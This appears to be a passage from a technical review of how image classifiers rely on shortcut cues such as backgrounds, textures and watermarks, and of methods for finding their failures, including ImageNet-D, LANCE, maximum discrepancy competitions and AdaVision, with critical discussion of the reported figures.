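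Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, but their test suppressed texture less than shape. In their measurements on ImageNet photographs, smoothing at almost the same setting left about 52% of the texture signal, while the finer grid left about 18% of the shape signal. A network that depends heavily on texture could still do well with half of it. Burgert and colleagues also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, and such easy pictures may contain several cues that are each enough to identify the object.

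The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Cue conflict shows which cue a network follows when two disagree, while suppression shows how well it classifies images when one cue is removed. A network that can recognise a cat by either its outline or its fur will lose little accuracy when one of them is removed, but may still label the cat an elephant when its fur is replaced with elephant skin.

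Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the ratio. A network that labels 8% of pictures by shape and 2% by texture has the same shape bias as one that labels 80% by shape and 20% by texture. The bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, with no improvement on shapes. It also depends on which labels count. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could give any of their labels, their answers matched the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. When only a short list of classes counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and pictures. The ratio ignores answers that match neither cue, which made up three quarters of the total in the unrestricted case.

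People had trouble with the pictures too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name either the shape or the texture, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore reflect difficulty identifying the textures. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many of the pictures seemed hard to recognise.

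As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 pictures from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as "hourglass", and ten that they recognise by texture, such as "brain coral". They score each cue separately by the position $r_i$ of the correct class in the network's full ranking:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct first choice counts 1, a correct second choice one half, and so on. Human agreement rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. This is a better measure of whether a network can use each cue, but it doesn't fully replace the conflict test, because a network can recognise a texture without preferring it to a shape. Despite these criticisms, people probably do rely more on overall shape than the networks of 2018 did, but the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

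### The watermark and the carton

Backgrounds and textures usually have some connection with the object, but a watermark has none, so any reliance on it is clearly a shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the 50 validation pictures has it, and a ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

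ImageNet-W is the ImageNet validation set with a transparent watermark across the centre of every picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut". Its wording differs from that on the training pictures because the ImageNet-W paper found that the presence of a watermark mattered and its content did not. The paper reports the loss of accuracy over all 1,000 classes, the rise in the average probability that a model gives to "carton", and the gain in accuracy on real cartons.

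| Model | Loss over all classes | Rise in "carton" probability | Gain on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.7 | 7.56 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted ImageNet | 17.3 | 4.91 | 52 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 6.2 | 0.82 | 34 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, zero-shot) | 4.4 | 0.01 | 12 |

All figures are percentage points. Adding a watermark unrelated to the object made every model better at recognising cartons, which is hard to explain unless they use the watermark as a shortcut. To explain CLIP's result, Li, Evtimov and colleagues point to similar watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection of the kind used to train such models.

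The accuracy loss over all classes is weaker evidence. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the lost answers probably went to other classes. The watermark also covers part of the object, which would hurt a classifier even if it didn't associate watermarks with cartons. A control mark of the same size and transparency that doesn't resemble writing would help to separate the two effects. The two measures also differ for the vision transformer, whose overall loss is less than a quarter of ResNet-50's but whose gain on cartons is nearly as large.

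The gain on cartons is the more specific measure, but it is based on only 50 photographs. CLIP's 12-point gain amounts to six photographs, as does the difference between the two ResNet-50s. ResNet-50 got 20 more cartons right with the watermark than without it, which is enough to establish that it uses the watermark, but the sample is too small to rank models whose gains differ by a few points.

### Removing one shortcut and strengthening another

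Li, Evtimov and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when a network can use several shortcuts and training removes one. For UrbanCars, they pasted cars onto street or country backgrounds and put a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and the second object each independently match the type of car 95% of the time, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

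Standard training gave 97.6% accuracy on pictures with the training mixture. The first row of the table shows how many points the network lost when a cue didn't match. The other rows cover two methods for reducing its reliance on such cues. Group DRO trains a network to do as well as possible on the group of pictures it does worst on, and it requires labels that define the groups. Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose the second method, Last Layer Ensemble.

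| Training | Wrong background | Wrong second object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, second-object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With standard training, accuracy falls by 69.2 points to 28.4% when both cues are wrong, while the losses from getting each cue wrong on its own add up to only 26.5 points. Random guessing would score 50%, so the network must be following the cues. Either cue can make up for the other, so a test that changes only one of them misses most of the loss.

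When the labels covered only the background, reliance on it fell and reliance on the second object more than doubled. The reverse happened when the labels covered only the second object. This is because, when groups are defined only by the type of car and its background, the second object still matches the car 95% of the time within every group, so a network can do well on all of those groups by switching to the second object. The loss with both cues wrong still fell by more than 10 points in each case, so partial labels helped somewhat overall.

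Methods that try to infer the shortcut without labels had a similar problem. After one pass through the training data, the standard network's answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and with the second object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice emphasises the pictures that such a half-trained network gets wrong. Stopping the first network after one pass reduced the accuracy loss from a wrong background to 8.1 points but raised the loss from a wrong second object to 13.3. Stopping after two passes gave losses of 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the second object.

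The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on repainted pictures reduced its accuracy loss on such pictures from 69.4 to 64.0 points. Its gain on watermarked cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs, and its background gap rose from 5.2 to 5.7 points, or roughly 19 of 4,050 pictures. Differences this small could easily be noise. SWAG, the network trained on Instagram images, is a clearer case. With only its last layer retrained on ImageNet, it lost 20 points on artistic renditions, while an ordinary vision transformer of the same design lost 50. But SWAG's background gap was larger, at 10.4 points compared with the ordinary transformer's 5.4.

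Last Layer Ensemble trains several final layers on top of one network, each on pictures altered in a different way. Another layer estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The results are good, but someone has to know the shortcuts in advance, and the alterations used in training closely resemble those in the tests.

### Photographs with the cue but without the object

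To find unknown shortcuts, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that trigger a class even when its object is absent. They call such cues harmful. Bird feeders trigger "hummingbird", graffiti triggers "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves trigger "koala".

They started from the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel perturbations, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of 2,048 features. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find combinations of weighted features that vary together across its training pictures. Each combination $l$ contributes $\alpha_l(x)$ to the score. To see what a combination responds to, they altered a plain grey picture to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. If, for example, the altered picture showed a bird feeder and no bird, and the network confidently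 called it a hummingbird, the feeder was a candidate for a misleading cue.

A researcher then looked at ten combinations per class, along with the training pictures that activated each one most strongly. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person had checked the results, 322 cues in 230 classes remained. The final step depends on human judgement, but the search can cover far more possible shortcuts than a person looking for them by hand.

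Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet to check the cues on real photographs. It has 75 pictures for each of 100 cues, and two people had to agree that each picture showed the cue and not the object. Real photographs avoid the artefacts of cutting and pasting. They also avoid a subtler problem with masks, which leave an object's shape visible when they black it out along its outline.

The score compares these pictures with ordinary test pictures of the class. If $x$ shows a hummingbird and $x'$ shows only a feeder, the measure is the probability that the network gives the real bird the higher confidence:

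$$\text{AUC}_k = P\big(p_k(x) > p_k(x')\big).$$

A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The perturbation-resistant ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 over the 100 cues. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet-1k alone and 0.910 when first pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-21K has separate classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders.

The perturbation-resistant ResNet-50's low score partly reflects how the pictures were selected. The search was based on this network, and a picture qualified only if at least two of four networks, including this one, assigned it to the class. A network can also score high while misclassifying many pictures. If its confidence in "hummingbird" is 0.99 for real hummingbirds and 0.80 for feeders, it scores a perfect 1 but still classifies every feeder as a hummingbird.

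As with the limousines in ImageNet-A, there may also have been no better label, since ImageNet-1k has no class for bird feeders. Cases where the right label was available are more convincing. Some of the pictures show bees on a feeder, and the networks labelled them "hummingbird" although "bee" was an option. They labelled fountains "fireboat" because of the jet of water.

Hard ImageNet tests whether a classifier's answer changes when the object is removed. It contains 15 ImageNet classes, among them "dog sled" and "patio", for which people judged that a network's five most important features all responded to something other than the object. The objects in these classes are often small or off-centre. The dataset includes their outlines so that anyone can remove them. A Swin transformer classified 80.6% of the intact pictures correctly, and 59.3% when a patch of background covered the object.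 On a comparison set of other classes, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 18.5%. The paper acknowledges that when only dogs and snow remain, "dog sled" may still be the best label available. It therefore also measures confidence in the original class, which fell much less for the hard classes than for the others.

*SpurLens* (2025) extends the search for cues to multimodal language models, using the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet. A language model proposes 32 candidate cues for each class, and the method reports the one with the largest gap in accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 17.3 points for alligators and water and 5.3 for tench (a freshwater fish) and reeds. Picking the largest of many gaps will overstate its size somewhat, as it did with ObjectNet's rooms. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare heatmaps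 from several networks to find where in the picture a known cue has its effect. They found several distinct patterns within a single dataset, which an average over all its pictures would have merged.

### Using the gap to compare training methods

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, $p(y\mid x)$. Once the background has settled most of the training pictures, little error is left to push it towards the animal. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested an alternative that learns how probable an image is given its label, $p(x\mid y)$, and then picks

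$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\, p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

Such a model has to account for the whole picture, bird and background alike, so it can't stop learning at the background. For images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The model adds noise $\epsilon$ to a picture and tries to predict that noise under each possible label $y$. When the labels are equally common, it chooses the one with the smallest average error:

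$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon\|^2\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the picture with an amount of noise set by $t$. This takes many runs of the network for every picture.

On Waterbirds, the generative classifier scored 79.4% on its worst group of birds, compared with 32.2% for standard training. On pictures with the same mixture as the training set, it scored 96.8%, compared with 88.8%. It also did better than standard training under the shifts in three other image sets, of faces, tissue samples and satellite pictures. On the faces, it beat the best alternative by only half a point (69.4% against 68.9%).

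These results support the method, with some reservations. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every model from scratch and chose settings without looking at the rare groups, which is fair to all the methods but produces weak baselines. By comparison, ordinary training got about 60% of the minority birds right in the work on partial group labels mentioned earlier. The comparison also changes the architecture along with the training objective. The generative classifier showed some effective robustness (accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts) on the faces but none on Waterbirds, where its accuracy on the worst group was about what its higher ordinary accuracy would predict. Its accuracy there was also 17 points lower on the worst group than on the training mixture, which suggests that it still makes some use of the background.

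In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid one of ten textures over each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They controlled the strength of this shortcut by varying how often the texture matched the class in training. They kept seven image representations fixed, six from pretrained networks and one consisting of the raw pixels, and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The table gives the averages.

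| Texture matches the class in training | Matching test pictures | Conflicting test pictures | Cue gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 33.2 |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 46.4 |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 88.6 |

The classifier in the bottom row does best on matching pictures but worst of the four on conflicting ones, so a test with only matching pictures would rank it first. As the share of training pictures with matching textures rises to 75%, the gap grows mostly because accuracy on matching pictures improves, while accuracy on conflicting ones falls by only 12 points. Accuracy on conflicting pictures drops sharply when the texture always matches, because the training set then contains no counterexamples. The overlays are artificial, so the exact figures won't apply to natural shortcuts, but even a minority of counterexamples evidently makes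 a large difference.

Park and colleagues then trained whole networks, first on pictures whose textures predicted the label only at chance level, then on pictures whose textures predicted it strongly. Accuracy on conflicting pictures was 30.5% after the first stage, 4.7% after one pass through the second kind of data, and zero after 48 passes.

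## Searching for failures with image generators, disagreeing models and people

Researchers have to suspect a cue before they can test it by editing pictures, and screening existing photographs can only find failures that are already in the collection. Some researchers therefore search for failures more actively. Their candidate images may come from an image generator, a huge collection of unlabelled photographs or people trying to fool a model. Each search also needs a rule for selecting images and a way of checking their labels.

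### Objects in unlikely places

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) made the test images in *ImageNet-D* with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written prompts. They took the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet and paired each one with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, which gives 61,811 pairs. Typical prompts were "a backpack in the wheat field" and "a knitted backpack". They labelled each image with the object named in its prompt.

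CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 94% to 96% of these pictures correctly before any selection, compared with 75% of ImageNet and 67% of ObjectNet. The generator probably draws objects in a clear, typical form, which makes them easy to recognise even in an odd setting.

To make the set hard, Zhang and colleagues kept only images that four models all misclassified: three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Graduate students then checked that each image was valid, showed a single class and was of good quality. Mechanical Turk workers judged a sample, answering whether they could recognise the labelled object in the image and whether what was shown could be used as that object. A yes to either question counted as agreement with the label, and agreement was 91%. The second question makes sense for objects in strange materials, but it also allows things that serve the same purpose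 as the labelled object without being one. The finished set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the shared-failure rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The middle column of the table gives those results for the three models they tested.

| Model | ImageNet | Shared failures from ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | – | 12.6% |
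| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | – | 9.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVa | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

They conclude that failures on generated images transfer to new models about as well as failures on photographs do. But in the same results, the screen lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs even further, which suggests that it causes most of the drop.

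The scores of LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, two multimodal language models from 2023, are not comparable with the others because these models only had to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVa performed at chance on ImageNet-D.

Some of the mistakes look like background shortcuts. CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks" and a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket". Such errors were rare among the unselected background images, about 96% of which CLIP labelled correctly. Four augmentation methods that reduced a ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C did not help on ImageNet-D. Pretraining a ConvNeXt on ImageNet-22K did help, most of all with unusual backgrounds.

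### Editing one part of a caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts with a real photograph. One model writes a caption for it, and a language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (a photograph may become a sculpture). Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption, changing the rest as little as it can. Automatic checks drop rewrites that come too close to the name of the class and edits that do not match the rewritten caption. *LANCE* does not select edits by whether the tested classifiers get them wrong, so the average loss describes the whole set of edits.

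Prabhu and colleagues began with 750 validation pictures from the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet. As a control, they passed the pictures through the generator with the captions unchanged. As a baseline, they replaced a random word in the caption.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Caption unchanged | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
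| Random word replaced | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| One element changed | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The losses of 4 to 8 points are far smaller than the 40 to 60 points that classifiers lose on ImageNet-D, where the screen has removed the easy images. The control shows that the generator does no harm when it only reproduces a picture, but an edit can do more damage. Fifteen people judged 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If 5% of the edits make the original label wrong, a classifier that is right 80% of the time will lose about 4 points without making any new mistakes. That would explain most of ResNet-50's loss, although 50 images are too few to estimate the share of wrong labels precisely.

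Changes of background affected the networks' confidence most, and human judges gave them the lowest marks for carrying out the requested change, 3.3 out of 5. Some edits altered more than the caption specified. For example, turning a woman into a lifeguard also changed her apparent gender and build. LANCE is therefore better for finding possible weaknesses than for measuring them. ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies, which suggests that it relies on the breed of dog to recognise the sled.

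### Searching for a description

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, searched for descriptions that make failures more likely. For a class $y$ and a classifier $f$, they wanted a description $z$ such that

$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\big) > P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big).$$

They first generated images of the class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and collected the ones that a ResNet-50 got badly wrong. A captioning model described these images. They then generated new images from the descriptions and measured the failure rate again. The failures that suggested the descriptions do not inflate this rate, because it comes from new images that were not selected for being misclassified.

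| Class and added description | All failures | One particular confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

A net makes the network 3,721 times as likely to confuse the subject with a fence, but it still makes this mistake in only 2% of the generated pictures. Wiles and colleagues had to generate 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats from the plain prompt to find 20 that the network called snow leopards.

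On ImageNet photographs of the three classes, the same network's failure rates were 16%, 8% and 18%, so the generated pictures were much easier, like the unselected images behind ImageNet-D. They were also a distorted sample, since about 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, a colour that occurs in roughly one crayfish in 10,000. The automatic search also missed a more effective description, Persian cats walking in snow, which raised the overall failure rate to 8.15%.

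Wiles and colleagues also produced failures in bulk. They captioned the photographs in ImageNet-A, generated up to 1,000 images from each caption and kept misclassified ones, which gave 12,332 images for a ResNet-50 and 9,536 for a vision transformer. On the ResNet-50 set, a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start failed on 78% of the images, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K failed on 39% to 53%. The labels come from the prompts, and the generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even when the prompt was unambiguous. Selecting misclassified images will keep most of those mistakes, so such a set needs people to check it.

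### Whether generated failures recur in photographs

Wiles and colleagues tested this for two of their descriptions. They took 30 pictures from Google Image Search for each of "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net". The ResNet-50 classified two of the flies on flowers as bees and four of the crayfish in nets as chainlink fences. It made neither mistake on the pictures for "fly" and "crayfish".

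There were six errors in 120 pictures. If flowers made no difference, both bee errors would fall among the flower pictures about one time in four. If nets made no difference, all four fence errors would fall among the net pictures about one time in 18. Both results together would occur by chance about one time in 70, so the effect is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The observed error rates of 7% and 13% are well above the 0.7% and 1.7% in the generated pictures, which again suggests that the generator produces pictures that are easy to classify.

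The failures also occurred with images from other generators. With DALL·E 2, the network classified none of 30 flies as bees when the prompt didn't mention a flower, but nine when it did. With Stable Diffusion, failures on crayfish rose from 4 to 16 out of 30 when the prompt described them in a net, but failures on flies rose only from 1 to 2.

The evidence that failures on ImageNet-D carry over to real photographs is indirect. Zhang and colleagues did not look for photographs of the scenes that fooled their models, such as a plunger on a badminton court, so their results do not show that real versions of those scenes would fool a classifier. They did train a ResNet-18 on 111,098 generated images that the filter models had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 21.5% to 26.1%, compared with 24.8% after training on the same number of extra ImageNet pictures, so the generated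 images helped it classify real ones. Accuracy on ImageNet-D rose much more, from 8.6% to 27.9%, so part of what the network learned was probably specific to generated images.

Prabhu and colleagues point out that other test sets support some of LANCE's findings, such as classifiers' tendency to recognise howler monkeys by the colours around them. Real photographs of sleds pulled by other breeds would test the dog sled finding.

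### Photographs on which two models disagree

If an image has exactly one correct class and two classifiers give different answers, at most one of them can be right. Disagreement therefore reveals an error before anyone has labelled the image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, built a competition between classifiers on this principle, called the maximum discrepancy competition. It works as follows:

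1. Collect a large set of unlabelled photographs. Wang and colleagues downloaded 168,000 from Flickr, for the same 200 classes as ImageNet-A, all uploaded after 2013 to avoid overlap with ImageNet.
2. Run every classifier on every photograph.
3. For each pair of classifiers, find the $k$ photographs on which their answers are furthest apart. Both must be at least 80% confident, and no more than three photographs may share the same predicted label.
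4. Ask people two yes-or-no questions about each of these photographs: does it contain what the first classifier named, and does it contain what the second one named?
5. Work out each classifier's accuracy on the photographs for each pair, and combine the results into a ranking.

The distance in the third step comes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. It adds up the weights of the links $e$ on the shortest path between the two labels:

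$$d(y,y') = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{path}(y,y')} w(e), \qquad w(e)\propto 2^{-l(e)},$$

where $l(e)$ is the depth in the tree of the link's upper end. Links near the top weigh most, so a confusion between very different things counts for more than one between two breeds of dog. The distance from "fountain" to "church" is 0.0859, about 23 times the distance from "drake" to "American coot", both of which are water birds.

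With $m$ classifiers, people have to label at most $k\,m(m-1)/2$ photographs, however large the collection. Wang and colleagues had 11 classifiers and set $k$ to 30, giving 1,650 photographs. Five graduate students labelled them all. Adding a twelfth classifier would require another 330.

For the ranking, let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of classifier $i$ on the photographs chosen for the pair $i$ and $j$. The ratios $b_{ij}=a_{ij}/a_{ji}$ form a matrix $B$, and the scores $r$ satisfy $Br=\lambda r$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $B$. A classifier's score therefore rises more when it outperforms a high-scoring classifier than when it outperforms a low-scoring one.

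Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the photographs, neither was right on 13.6%, and both were right on the remaining 32.9%. The principle rules out this last case, but it holds only when a single label applies to a photograph. The photographs that both classifiers got right contained two objects, such as guacamole in a mortar, and each classifier had named a different one.

The final ranking is close to the one on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89, though the ranks in their table give 0.87. EfficientNet-B7 and a ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram pictures swapped the top two places, and PNASNet-5-Large fell from third to seventh. VGG16BN, tenth on ImageNet, overtook ResNet-101. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks like VGG may generalise better to hard images, but this is a lot to infer from one trained copy of each network and 30 photographs per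 pair. The confidence rule also affects the ranking, because it leaves out errors made with low confidence. If two networks make the same number of errors, the one with higher confidence in its errors will do worse.

Some of the photographs that decided the contest clearly show classifiers relying on shortcuts. They confidently labelled a basketball court as a basketball, an underwater scene as a snorkel and toast as a toaster.

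The method misses failures that models share. VGG16BN and ResNet-34 give the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, and a search for their disagreements would miss all of them. ImageNet-D does the opposite, keeping only images that all the filter models get wrong. Two models can also improve together without this being visible in their disagreements, so the competition ranks classifiers but does not measure how good they are.

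### Making images that models must disagree on

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, closed the loophole of the two objects and made their images from scratch. They chose two models, A and B, and two classes, $a$ and $b$, and gave an image $x$ the score

$$c(x) = \min\big\{p_A(a\mid x),\; 1-p_A(b\mid x),\; p_B(b\mid x),\; 1-p_B(a\mid x)\big\}.$$

Each model evaluated every class separately, so it could detect several classes or none. The score is high only if A is confident that the image contains $a$ and not $b$, while B is confident of the reverse. If the image contains both, each model has missed one of them, and if it contains neither, each has detected a class that isn't there. So at least one model is wrong about any image with a high score.

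Golan and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score. They did this for nine models that classify handwritten digits and seven models trained on CIFAR-10. People then rated how likely each class was to be present. Thirty people saw 720 of the digit images and 100 ordinary digits, and another 60 people took part in two rounds of the CIFAR-10 version.

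When both models were ordinary networks, people usually recognised nothing in the images, so both models were wrong. A model that learns what each digit looks like, much as the generative classifiers described earlier do, best predicted people's judgements of digits. For CIFAR-10, a hybrid of that approach and ordinary training did best. No model predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, it was instead a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet that came closest to people's judgements.

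These images are a severe test of whether a model's decision rule resembles a person's. A model's accuracy on them is not an estimate of its accuracy on photographs, because nothing keeps the images similar to photographs. The method is also hard to scale up, because ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of classes for every two models, and 1,000 classes would give 999,000.

### People who try to fool a model

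People can also propose the images. According to Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021), the CATS4ML challenge relied on people's intuition to spot images that models confidently misclassify. Google wanted unaltered images that people could interpret reliably. The images came from Open Images, a collection of about nine million images with mostly machine-generated labels.

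In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024), participants looked through machine-labelled images for 23 target labels, including "muffin", "nurse" and "funeral", and submitted cases where they thought the machine was wrong. The ten participants submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs, about a quarter of them for "bird".

A pool of 41 paid raters from the United States, India and Canada judged whether the label applied in each image-label pair, giving 19 answers per pair. Another 56 raters from the United States and India reviewed 8,326 pairs on which the first raters had disagreed with each other or with a model, giving 14 answers per pair. Parrish and colleagues counted a pair as clear if at least 66% of the answers agreed. By that standard, the label clearly applied in 40.3% of the pairs and clearly did not in 21.2%, and the other 38.5% were ambiguous. People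 looking for images that fool a machine evidently also find many that other people disagree about, such as a picture of a picture of a bird.

They then ran six of Google's models, all variants of one architecture, on the 6,564 clear pairs.

| Models fooled | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,784 | 27.2% |
| One or two | 2,633 | 40.1% |
| Three to five | 1,437 | 21.9% |
| All six | 710 | 10.8% |

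The raters also sorted the errors into seven types. The most common was visual similarity, such as mistaking a bat for a bird, and this type was the most closely linked to pairs that fooled many models. The misleading cue here is the animal's own shape, so the error is not a shortcut in the narrow sense. These figures cannot be compared with scores on ImageNet-A, because answering a yes-or-no question about one label is a different task from choosing one class out of 1,000.

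Paritosh (2021) argues in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* that test sets contain too few examples with real ambiguity. The ambiguous third of the submissions could help correct that, for instance by testing whether a model is unsure about the same images as people are. These submissions can't be used to count errors, because they have no agreed answer.

### A person and a retrieval model

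*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that helps a person search for a model's failures in LAION-5B, a web collection of five billion images. The user types a topic, such as "banana". CLIP retrieves matching images, the model under test classifies them, and the user marks some of the answers as right, wrong or off the topic. AdaVision then combines CLIP's numerical representation of the topic with those of up to three marked images, preferably failures, and retrieves images close to the result, so each round moves towards images like those the model got wrong. A language model, GPT-3, suggests further topics based on those with the most failures.

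Forty people with training in machine learning tried it on classifiers, object detectors and captioning systems, for 15 to 20 minutes per round. They found nearly twice as many failures as with a plain CLIP search. Twelve of them found at least two distinct groups of failures with it, compared with one person using the plain search.

The next test covered six ImageNet classes and two networks, the large vision transformer ViT-H/14 and a ResNet-50. To see whether the groups were real, Gao and colleagues retrieved new images for each topic and labelled the first 50 that matched it. They counted an answer as a failure only if the network named something not in the picture. They compared AdaVision with two versions of Domino, a program that automatically clusters a network's errors on the ImageNet validation set and captions each cluster.

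| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the class only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two versions | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The users searched only for failures of ViT-H/14, but their topics were even harder for the ResNet-50. The table makes Domino look better than it was because it leaves out captions that made no sense or did not mention the class. These were 62% of captions for one version and 33% for the other.

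Several of the groups suggest that ViT-H/14 relies on shortcuts. It labelled bananas on a kitchen counter "microwave", and a witch's hat and a broom "cauldron" with no cauldron present. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 600 images from the AdaVision topics.

| Training images | New images from the same topics | Google images for those topics | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
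| 600 ordinary images of the classes | 82.5% | 82.9% | 88.5% |
| 600 images from the topics | 91.2% | 90.6% | 88.4% |

The failures recurred on pictures from a different source (first row). Ordinary images of the same classes produced about half of the gain, so the rest is due to the choice of images. Accuracy on related classes such as "microwave" did not fall, which suggests that the network had not simply learned to avoid those answers.

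Fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, with 30 photographs per class and deliberately varied errors, had achieved almost nothing. This experiment used 100 images per class in five coherent groups, which probably made the failures easier to correct. However, ViT-H/14 is also a far stronger network than the ResNet-50 used earlier.

Later methods automate more of the search. SpurLens (2025), described earlier, gets its candidate cues from a language model. The model will tend to list associations that people write about, such as feeders and hummingbirds, so SpurLens would probably have missed the watermark on cartons.

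### Cost, coverage and dependence on the model

| Method | Source of candidates | Human effort | Models that steer the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | 61,811 combinations of object and setting | Students check images, crowd workers check a sample | Four filter models |
| LANCE | Edits of 750 photographs | 15 people check 50 images | None of the classifiers under test |
| Wiles and colleagues | Millions of generated images | A few spot checks | The network under test |
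| Maximum discrepancy | 168,000 photographs | 5 people label 1,650 images | Each pair of competitors |
| Controversial stimuli | Images made from noise | 90 people rate 480 or 820 images each | Each pair of competitors |
| CATS4ML | About 9 million images | Ten searchers, about 319,000 answers from raters | The models that labelled Open Images |
| AdaVision | 5 billion images | One person, 15 to 20 minutes per round | The network under test |

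CATS4ML needed about 450 answers from raters for every pair that clearly fooled all six models. The maximum discrepancy competition needs far fewer labels because people see only photographs on which two models disagree, but it gives no failure rate. AdaVision takes little time if someone wants to examine only a few classes, but covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes with one 20-minute round each would take about 330 hours.

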